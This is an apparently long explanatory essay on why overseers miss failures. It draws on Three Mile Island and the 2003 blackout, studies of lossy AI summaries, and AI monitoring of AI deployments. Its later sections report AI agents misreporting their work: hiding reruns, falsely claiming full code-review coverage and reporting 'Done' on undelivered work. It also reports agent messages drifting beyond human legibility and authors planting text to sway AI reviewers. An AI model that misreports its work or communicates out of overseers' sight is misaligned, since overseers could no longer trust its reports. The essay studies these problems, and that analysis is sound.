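In March 1979, a reading that no official had a motive to falsify misled operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, describes the sequence of events. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down as intended. The valve should have closed thirteen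 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that held it open. When the control system cut the power to close the valve, the light went off, whether or not the valve actually closed. The operators saw that the light was off and took this to mean that the valve had shut.

The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped through it in the first 100 minutes. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was rising. They concluded that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core eventually melted.

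Other readings suggested that the valve was open. The drainpipe below it was unusually hot, but the operators were used to high temperatures there because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing distinguished the important ones from the rest. The alarm printer fell more than two hours behind events. The operators stopped the leak only after a supervisor who had just come on shift suggested closing a backup valve.

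The owners had added the light after the same kind of valve stuck open at the plant a year earlier, so that operators would notice if it happened again. A switch that detected the valve's actual position would have been more useful. At that moment the light was probably worse than no indicator, because without one the operators would have had a stronger reason to check the pipe temperature. The commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on warnings from a similar incident at another plant.

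Any overseer who tracks orders issued, funds released or software updates sent can make the same mistake. These indicators accurately record what the overseer did but contain no information about what happened at the receiving end.

### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the failure to northern Ohio and the control room of the power company FirstEnergy. Operators there relied on software that sounded an alarm and updated a log whenever something important changed on the network. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the software stalled without giving any sign that it had.

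| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room |
| 2:32 | A neighbouring company telephones about a line that has briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has had no alarm |
| 2:41 | The main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over with the alarm software still stalled |
| 2:54 | The backup server fails too |
| 3:05 | The first of three major power lines touches a tree and disconnects |
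| 3:08 | Technicians finish restarting the main server but do not check with the operators that alarms are working |
| 3:32, 3:41 | The second and third lines disconnect |
| 3:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the system is not working properly |
| 4:06 | A fourth line disconnects, and the failure spreads out of control |

For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the network was in good order. Neighbouring companies and the regional coordinator called with worrying reports that did not match what the operators could see. The technicians knew from an automatic page that a server had failed, but they had no procedure for telling the control room. The coordinator should have provided a second check, but its own network analysis software was out of action for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had switched off its automatic updates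 to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

The task force found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. Operators who believed nothing was wrong had no reason to take such an unpleasant step.

### Automation bias and the meaning of silence

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. It can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation despite good evidence against it or, like the Ohio operators, to miss a problem because the aid did not report it.

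In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. Half of the students also had a computer that flagged most of the important events. When the computer did not flag an event, those students noticed it 59 percent of the time. Students without a computer noticed 97 percent of the same events on the same gauges.

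This does not mean that people are better off without the aid. Suppose it flags a share *r* of all events, and people respond to everything it flags and to 59 percent of the rest. The aid then beats unaided watching if:

*r* + 0.59 × (1 − *r*) > 0.97

This holds when *r* is above about 93 percent. An aid that good reduces misses, but all the remaining misses are events it did not flag, and an overseer who sees only what the aid flags will not know about them. The threshold comes from students in a laboratory rather than trained operators, so it is only a rough guide.

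Silence is weaker evidence than it feels, for a reason that has nothing to do with psychology. Let *d* be the probability that the alarm system is down, and *m* the probability that a working system misses a fault. Then:

P(silence | fault) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*

Even if a working system never misses a fault (*m* is zero), a fault will still go unannounced with probability *d*, the chance that the system is down. By Bayes' rule, silence can therefore reduce the odds of a fault by a factor of at most 1/*d*. If *d* is 5 percent, that limit is 20, however sensitive the alarm is. A backup raises the limit only if it can fail separately, and FirstEnergy's backup had inherited the stalled software.

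A long silence may even be a bad sign. Suppose a control room normally gets six alarms an hour, arriving at random, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the system has just died. A working system would stay silent for a whole hour with probability e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent. After an hour without an alarm, the probability that the system is dead is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025) ≈ 80%

An operator who knew the usual rate of alarms could work this out, at least roughly, without any new instrument. But noticing that something has stopped happening takes some effort, and operators normally welcome a quiet hour.

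## What do AI summaries leave out or change?

The computers in Saigon and Ohio handled grades, readings and alarms. Language models can also condense free text, so an overseer can now read one page instead of a thousand reports. The page will be fluent and most of its sentences may be accurate, so researchers have begun to ask whether someone who reads only the summary would make the same decision as someone who reads the whole document.

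### When a summary changes the decision

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on large American companies in the S&P 100 index. They used 300 extracts from quarterly filings, in which managers discuss the company's results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. One model condensed each document to about 4 percent of its length. A second, the decision model, read either the document or its summary and gave probabilities that the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish.

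A summary has high *information fidelity* if it leads to the same decision as the full text. Lee and colleagues measured the loss of fidelity in two ways. The *decision flip rate* is the share of documents for which the most probable verdict changes. *Total variation distance* measures how far the probabilities move, whether or not the verdict changes:

distance = ½ × Σ |*p*(verdict after summary) − *p*(verdict after full document)|

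The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes across the three verdicts. Suppose a full filing gives 40 percent bullish, 38 percent neutral and 22 percent bearish, and its summary gives 37, 41 and 22. The distance is only ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, but the top verdict flips from bullish to neutral. If the filing instead gives 60 percent bullish, 20 percent neutral and 20 percent bearish, and the summary gives 45, 20 and 35, the distance is 0.15, five times as large, but the top verdict is still bullish. The flip rate matters more to an overseer who must decide yes or no, while the distance matters more to one who sets a budget in proportion to the risk.

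A decision model does not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had it read the original documents again.

| What the decision model read | Flip rate, filings | Flip rate, investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary by a model told to keep qualifications | 21.2% | 22.1% |
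| The best-supported of two such summaries, after a check against the document | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Plain summaries changed the decision for nearly a third of the filings, more than four times the rate for rereading. The average distance tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15. Longer summaries helped only a little. On a smaller set of documents, decisions still changed much more often than with rereading, even when the limit rose from 5 bullet points to 40.

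To find out what the summaries left out, the researchers split each document into single facts and labelled them as headlines, context or boilerplate. "Profits rose by 12 percent" would be a headline, and "mainly because we sold a building" would be context. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the plain summaries. The researchers then added the missing context back to the summaries that had changed a decision. This restored the original decision in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. About 20 percentage points of the recovery therefore came from the context itself rather than the extra text. Most of the changed decisions did not reverse, so lost context is only part of the explanation.

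The choice of summarising model also affected decisions. Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that, on average, summaries from any two of them led to the same decision on about 75 percent of the documents. Some models' summaries led to more bearish decisions and others' to more bullish ones. An overseer who sends every report through one model may get the same bias each time, and averaging across reports would not remove it.

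The method in the last row of the table uses an AI agent that looks for disagreements between two summaries, searches the original for the disputed points and picks the summary with better support. It beat plain summaries clearly on filings. Its advantage over simply telling a model to keep qualifications was not statistically significant, so that one instruction, which costs almost nothing, probably accounts for most of the gain. (Letting the agent rewrite the summaries, instead of choosing between them, tended to make matters worse in early trials.)

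A flip is not necessarily a mistake, because the decision model's verdict on the full document may be wrong. The researchers also tried their method in a commercial product that forecasts share prices. Its forecasts were worse with plain summaries than with full documents, but 8.3 percent better with the checked summaries, as measured by the correlation between predicted and actual returns. This suggests that a good summary can help even a machine reader by removing distractions.

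The summarising models in the table (GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash) and the decision models were all small and cheap. A stronger summariser might keep more of the context, and a human analyst might notice that a bare headline needed explaining, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

### Overgeneralised science, and a comparison with people

In a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found a similar loss of qualifications in summaries of scientific research. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for conclusions broader than the research supported, such as "the drug helps patients" in place of "the drug helped these patients". Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

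Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human authors, which few studies of AI summaries do. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI as for people. For example, if 10 percent of the human summaries overgeneralised, about 35 percent of the AI ones would. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which is evidence against expecting better models to fix the problem on their own. But the newest models in the study date from early 2025. The human standard was also demanding, because the summaries came from people who write about science for a living, while an overseer without AI may realistically have only a tired junior official's summary, or none.

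### When the tone changes

A summary can keep the facts and still mislead by changing the tone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26 percent of cases.

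Some of those changes are probably labelling errors. The labelling model agreed with reviewers' own star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it erred independently on 8 percent of texts, it would give different labels to about 15 percent of the review-summary pairs whose tone was the same. It probably errs on a review and its summary together quite often, which would lower that figure. Lee and colleagues could subtract the effect of rereading, but this experiment had no such baseline.

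UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the stronger part of the study, an experiment in which 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, against 52 percent for those who read the originals. The university reports this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60 percent more likely. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

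The researchers had chosen summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, which is uncommon. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), each of the four models tested did this to about 4 percent of product reviews, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. If the 32-point effect applied to 4 percent of reviews and nothing else changed, purchases overall would rise by only about 1.3 points. The experiment shows that a summary with the wrong tone can change what people decide, but the net effect on a shopper who reads many summaries would probably be small. That small average is less reassuring for an overseer, because a single overly positive summary of a serious incident could do harm on its own.

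Alessa and colleagues conceded to a peer reviewer that they could not say whether human summarisers would do better or worse. They tested 18 remedies, none of which worked for every model and every problem. One method summarised the beginning, middle and end of a review separately, so that no part would be left out. With one of the Llama models, this made the summaries match the reviews' content more closely, but it doubled the share of summaries that drew too heavily on the opening.

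### What drops out of a phone call

Contact centres already use AI summaries for supervision. Managers judge staff by them, and the combined data feeds dashboards that show why customers call. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tested 20 models on 2,500 real calls and looked for 15 kinds of bias. For each kind, they labelled every turn of the conversation and every claim in the summary, then calculated what share of the call's labels also appeared in the summary.

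| Feature of the call | Average share of labels that survived |
|---|---|
| Which speakers took part | 98% |
| Level of urgency | 93% |
| Topics discussed | 77% |
| Kinds of action the employee took | 67% |
| Kinds of repetition | 62% |
| Types of name or number, such as a case number | 54% |

The summaries preserved the outline of a call much better than its details. They also often mixed up the order of events. If a summary places a customer's anger after the employee's solution instead of before it, a successful call looks like a failed one.

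A summary that leaves out repetition can hide something important. A customer who explains the same fault four times, for example, is usually getting frustrated. Repetition also matters in the case of the agent that tried forty times to open files it had no permission to read. A summary stating that the agent "attempted to open a restricted file" would be accurate, but a reader would take it for a slip.

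Larger models did somewhat better. Claude 4 Sonnet kept 71 percent of the types of name and number, while GPT-4.1 nano kept 45 percent. But within the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the average across all features by only 2.4 percentage points. How much a model shortened the text mattered more than its size. The typical summary was about one twenty-fourth as long as the call, and models that shortened more tended to lose more.

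Many of these losses are harmless, or even the point of summarising. A manager looking into complaints doesn't need every customer's phone number. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured what the summaries left out, but not whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

### Invention and omission

Public worry about AI summaries has mostly been about *invention*, where a summary includes a claim that the source does not support. Most of the losses described so far are *omissions*, where a summary leaves out something important from the source. The two can overlap when an omission makes a statement false, for example when a summary drops the words "in mice" from a sentence about a cure.

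Omissions are harder to detect than invented statements, which a person can find by checking each statement in the summary against the source. To find omissions, the person has to read the source itself, which for the company filings would mean reading about 25 times as much text, and then judge which of the missing facts mattered for the decision.

Someone who sees only the summary is even worse off, because nothing in it shows that a fact is missing. They may still spot an invented fact if it contradicts something they know.

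Automatic quality scores are of limited help in detecting what a summary leaves out. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had a model grade the summaries from 1 to 5, and the grades correlated only loosely (0.48) with the surviving share of labels. The researchers then gave nine of the models a prompt that warned them about the common biases. For all nine, the surviving share rose, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but the quality grade fell. Most of the improved summaries were also longer, which may explain the lower grades. Still, training a model to earn high grades of this kind might teach it to leave more out.

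### When many reports become one

A model is especially likely to leave things out when it merges many texts that disagree. Suppose 300 people comment on a plan and 15 object. A one-page summary has room for perhaps ten points, and the model may leave out the objection because so few people raised it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten public questions. Another 4,500 people wrote down their own view and rated an AI summary, including on how well it represented that view. The study trained a small model on these ratings, used it to judge summaries by 18 models, and found that they systematically under-represented minority positions. The judging model is fairly rough, as its scores correlated only about 0.48 with people's own ratings. General-purpose models did much worse as judges, which is a further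 reason not to rely on one AI model to certify that another's summary is fair.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how models merge texts. A model that reads conflicting reviews has to decide on the overall view and put it into words at the same time, and the summary often describes a consensus that does not exist. In the film reviews studied, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40 percent of films.

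Their remedy splits the job into three steps. A model extracts each critic's verdict on each aspect, a formula combines the verdicts, and a model then writes up the result. This worked well with both weak and strong models. Some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well without it, but smaller or differently trained ones did much worse. So AI summaries don't inevitably underplay minority views. The three-step method also lets an overseer look at the combined verdicts before any model turns them into prose.

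A summary used for monitoring needs to include rare reports of serious danger, even if fair representation would give them almost no space. If ten reports out of 10,000 mention a smell of gas, an overseer needs to hear about it whatever the other 9,990 contain. In an opinion survey, by contrast, a view held by 1 percent of people arguably deserves 1 percent of the summary.

Merging in stages makes such a report easier to lose. Suppose a company divides 10,000 reports at random into 100 batches of 100, a model summarises each batch, and another model summarises the summaries. Suppose also that a batch summary mentions a problem only if at least two reports in the batch raise it, which looks like a sensible way to filter out noise. The ten reports of gas will then go unmentioned if they all fall in different batches. The probability of that is about:

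(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 2/100) × … × (1 − 9/100) ≈ 63%

Ten people have reported the leak, but more often than not the final summary doesn't mention it, even though every model has followed its own rule correctly. A keyword search for "gas" across all 10,000 reports would have found every one that used the word.

### When AI reprocesses its own output

When summaries are themselves summarised, each pass can also add errors to those of the last. *ConCise* (2026) makes this argument about a model that keeps a running summary and rewrites it whenever new documents arrive. Once a rewrite drops a fact, the data processing inequality implies that no later rewrite can restore it unless a new document repeats it. The inequality does not determine how fast facts are lost. If each rewrite has a 95 percent chance of keeping a detail, the detail has about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty rewrites,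 by the arithmetic that Williamson applied to levels of management. The remedy in *ConCise* is to write a short conclusion after each round and never rewrite it, which means the list of conclusions keeps growing.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on repeated processing, though it mainly tested translation rather than summarising. Models translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 translations into Thai and back, it was about a small car receiving compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion.

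That example is close to a worst case. Translating into French and back did far less damage, and with randomness at its lowest setting, those texts barely changed after the first two rounds. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters. In a side experiment, models rephrased 30 news articles over and over in English, which is closer to what happens in a chain of reports. Facts gradually disappeared there too. People can also lose details this way. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which a story grew shorter and lost its unfamiliar details as one person after another retold it from memory.

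Repeated AI rewriting affects some decisions more than others. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times in succession. Predictions of hospital readmission stayed about as good as before, but diagnosis coding, which depends on fine clinical detail, got steadily worse. A hospital that checked its notes only against readmissions would have missed this decline.

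Stronger models also lose information in long chains, at least when they edit documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and computer code. Each task was paired with its reverse, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average. The average for all 19 models was 50 percent.

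GPT-4o preserved 15 percent of the content, while the tested version of GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72 percent. Results also depend heavily on the type of document, as most of the models could handle Python code without loss. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document still has the right number of entries.

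The average also hides how unevenly the damage happens. About 80 percent of the loss came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score in one round trip. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62 percent of the runs had no such failure in 20 edits, so an overseer who checked a few documents could easily pick only good ones. A short trial would also be a poor guide to results over a long chain of edits. GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 percent after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48 percent and Kimi K2.5 to 64 percent.

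## What happens when AI writes the reports and AI reads them?

Nobody stood to gain from the errors in those edited documents, but in a working organisation, whoever writes a report usually cares what its readers conclude. Many of those readers and some of the writers are now AI systems.

### Writing for machine readers

American listed companies file their annual reports with a federal regulator, and investors' software downloads them in bulk. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some of this software scored a filing's tone by counting negative words, so a company could improve its score by replacing those words with others.

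Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies wrote their filings differently when they expected machines to read them. Their main measure of machine readership was the share of a filing's downloads that came from machines. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Their second measure was the share of a company owned by investors with AI capabilities.

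A company with many machine readers might use fewer negative words because business is good, rather than to get a better reading from software. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the timing of a list of words that are negative in financial writing, which the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011. Before then, companies could not have been avoiding words because software would check for them using that list.

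An invented example shows the comparison. Suppose listed words make up 2.0 percent of all filings before 2011. Afterwards they make up 1.7 percent at companies with many machine readers and 1.9 percent at the others. The effect of machine readership is then:

(1.7 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 2.0) = −0.2 percentage points

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all companies, such as an economic recovery. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that measured negative sentiment fell as machine readership rose. They used the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that judges words in context, as a second event of the same kind. Companies adapted more if they needed outside finance or had less to fear from lawsuits.

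This is a mild form of indicator gaming. A reworded filing can still be accurate, and some of the changes companies made, such as formatting that software can parse easily, help every reader. The BERT result is more worrying for an overseer because it suggests that companies adapt to more capable software too. In 2025, a few academic authors went beyond careful wording and planted text in their manuscripts to sway AI reviewers.

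### AI-drafted police reports

A police officer's report is a local record, often the first written account of an arrest, and prosecutors, courts and city councils rely on it. Several companies now sell software that drafts these reports. Axon's Draft One, for example, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft, which the officer has to review.

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that vendors of report-drafting software may have an interest in what the reports contain. Axon also sells Tasers, drones and licence plate readers, all of which turn up in police reports and sometimes in lawsuits. Motorola Solutions, another of these vendors, bought the plate-reader maker Vigilant Solutions in 2019. In an old training slide, Vigilant advised police that if use of the reader "can be left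 out of the report, that is what is recommended". Its stated reason was to avoid teaching offenders how to escape detection, and it added that it never tried to hide anything from a court.

Stanley argues that a company that once had to persuade officers to leave something out could now build the omission into its software. He doubts that any vendor is doing this yet. His argument is about incentives, and nobody has documented a case.

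It's a good but limited argument. An officer who slants a report affects one case, but a vendor that changed its drafting instructions could slant reports in the same direction in every department that used the software. Suppose a city council wants to know how often plate readers lead officers to stop the wrong car. If the drafts tended not to mention the readers, the council's count would be too low no matter how many reports it searched.

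Review by the officer is a weak protection against this. Techdirt describes an AI draft in Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog. Anybody would catch that, but an officer in a hurry could easily miss an omission, especially if the case doesn't depend on it. Most departments are also badly placed to test the software. Roughly three quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, so they have very few technical staff. However, a vendor would be taking a large risk, because a defence lawyer could compare the reports with the recordings.

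### Agents that describe their own work

AI agents have been documented writing slanted reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models a research problem, then checked their write-ups against what they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

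On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower. After adjusting for time and excluding gains from outside the task's scope, Epoch put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Their transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all. Both also presented largely borrowed or useless methods as important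 new ideas. Owen and Bye say that little of this was directly untrue, and they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

That evidence came from two models working on one difficult problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a much easier task, and tested it more times. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to state how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's session, then compared that record with the agent's report. The table gives percentages of each model's runs.

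| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Grok-4.6 usually did not mention its gaps, but a check that counted only false statements would rank it as the most honest of the three. Across the 1,140 runs in the last row, 366 reviews covered every file and 409 falsely claimed to. Even if every complete review also claimed to be complete, only 366 / (366 + 409) ≈ 47 percent of such claims would have been true.

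The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had reviewed everything.

Results from everyday use look better. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. This figure is hard to compare with the previous one because it covers only severe cases and most coding tasks don't require a complete review. I still would not consider 2 percent negligible.

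 A company that runs 10,000 sessions a week would receive about 200 such reports, mixed in with 9,800 others.

Some reports overstate what was done because the agent checked the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the user never received the work, because the agent had uploaded it to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they took a signal sent to a valve as proof that the valve had closed.

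### When every report reads well

An inspector reading reports written by people can find some signs of weak work before checking any facts. Dates may contradict each other, a passage may be vague where it should be specific, or two factories may submit the same sentence. Weak work and weak writing often go together because both can result from haste.

Suppose half of all reports are sound, and that 80 percent of the sound reports and 30 percent of the weak ones read well. By Bayes' rule:

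P(sound | reads well) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

P(sound | reads badly) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 22%

If half of all reports are sound, and AI makes 99 percent of both the sound and the unsound ones read well, a well-written report has only a 50 percent chance of being sound. An inspector who still trusts good prose will be too confident. Repeated phrases also stop being a useful warning sign, because two honest factories may use the same model.

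Judging a report's reliability by how well it was written was never very fair. It counted against honest people who wrote badly or were working in a second language, and it did nothing to stop fluent liars. Most overseers have no time to check facts, and losing this clue matters most to them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving out most actions is reasonable, because nobody wants a list of every file an agent opened. But the share was no different in sessions where a person later had to correct the work, so a reader could not have used it to identify the sessions that needed attention. The reports also came to resemble the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it. A manager who compares the report with the plan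 may therefore be reassured in some of the cases that most need checking.

### Messages that people can't read

Agents increasingly report to other agents, and nothing requires them to do so in readable English. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to negotiate with each other and found that their messages drifted away from human language when training could change both programs. Training rewarded good deals, and a message only had to make sense to the other program. The researchers kept one program fixed to prevent the drift.

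The same pressure could act on today's agents. If developers reward a team of agents for finishing quickly and cheaply, the agents have a reason to shorten their messages, because shorter messages save money. A code such as "r3 as before, skip 7" works between agents that share a history, but a person who opens the log a month later can't tell what step 7 was. This can happen without any agent intending to hide anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the risks of such systems. It treats this separately from agents deliberately hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

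An overseer could ask another model to translate the messages, but would then depend on a summary of a source no person can read. Errors can pass from one model to the next even when the messages are in plain English. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from the agents working under it without verifying them.

### Checking every report

AI can also check far more reports than any inspectorate could. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are false, and the inspectors have time to investigate 250. If they choose at random, they will find two or three false reports. Now suppose a mediocre AI checker reads everything, catches 40 percent of the false reports and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It flags 40 + 198 = 238 reports. The inspectors have time to investigate all of them, and they find the 40 false ones. The chance of a false report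 being caught rises from 2.5 to 40 percent, which should deter some people from lying.

Company accounts provide some evidence of this deterrent effect. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon (2023) used a published machine-learning model to estimate the risk that a company would later have to correct its accounts. When machine readership was one standard deviation higher, that risk was 10 percent lower, and the probability of a high-risk rating was 31 percent lower. They found no such effect on the kinds of misreporting that older statistical methods could already detect.

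Machines have an advantage here because false accounts have to be consistent with many other figures. A manager who inflates sales may forget that the number of employees should have grown too. With 20 figures, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to compare. The researchers also found that retailers' accounts improved on this measure after investors began to get satellite data about the retailers.

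Actual misstatements fell along with the risk scores, which companies might have learned to lower without becoming more honest. More scrutiny should have uncovered more misstatements, so the fall probably reflects better behaviour, although managers may also have become better at hiding them. The contrast with the reworded filings makes sense because changing a word is easy and no outside record contradicts it, whereas a false sales figure can be checked against records that the manager doesn't control.

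AI readers are less dependable when they have to use judgement. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model to compare agents' claims with the log, hoping to measure how often the claims were false. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they found 63 unsupported claims, 37 of which the model had accepted, so they dropped the measure. The reasoning that another model writes down can also mislead AI monitors. And if reporters can run their drafts through the same checker before submitting them, the 40 percent in the example will soon shrink.

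How well a checker can catch failures depends largely on what it gets to see. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 study of AI-written research, concludes that the AI-based Stanford Agentic Reviewer can't be trusted in isolation, and that reviews that also examined the underlying artifacts exposed further kinds of failure.

 

The result in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) is consistent with a larger test at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) treats the test as a sign that checking the final manuscript can reveal little.

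Smyth and colleagues could establish which files an agent had covered by running a simple program on the log, without any AI judgement, because the surrounding software, not the agent, had recorded each action. Comparing two accounts by the same agent would have been much weaker evidence, since false accounts can agree with each other, as the farms' books and the purchasing office's books did perfectly in the Ukrainian potato fraud.

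## How is AI used to monitor AI deployments, and what has it missed?

A simple program can record which files an agent opened, but it can't judge whether the agent had a legitimate reason to open them. AI companies therefore have AI monitors read the transcripts first and pass suspicious ones to staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of their monitoring. In the summer of 2026, both had to explain serious incidents that they had failed to notice in time.

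### Summaries of summaries

The usual monitor is a *classifier*, a model that scores each exchange for particular kinds of harm. Because it scores exchanges one at a time, it misses harm that is visible only across many of them. For example, a user who tells Claude, Anthropic's model, to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases. A classifier also tends to find only the harms its developers anticipated.

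Anthropic ran into this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained the company's solution, *hierarchical summarisation*, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). It has four steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of words), into a few hundred. The summary has a set structure that covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
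2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions tell it to flag plainly harmful use even if no definition covers it.
4. Staff read the reports that this classification picks out and open the cited interactions to check them.

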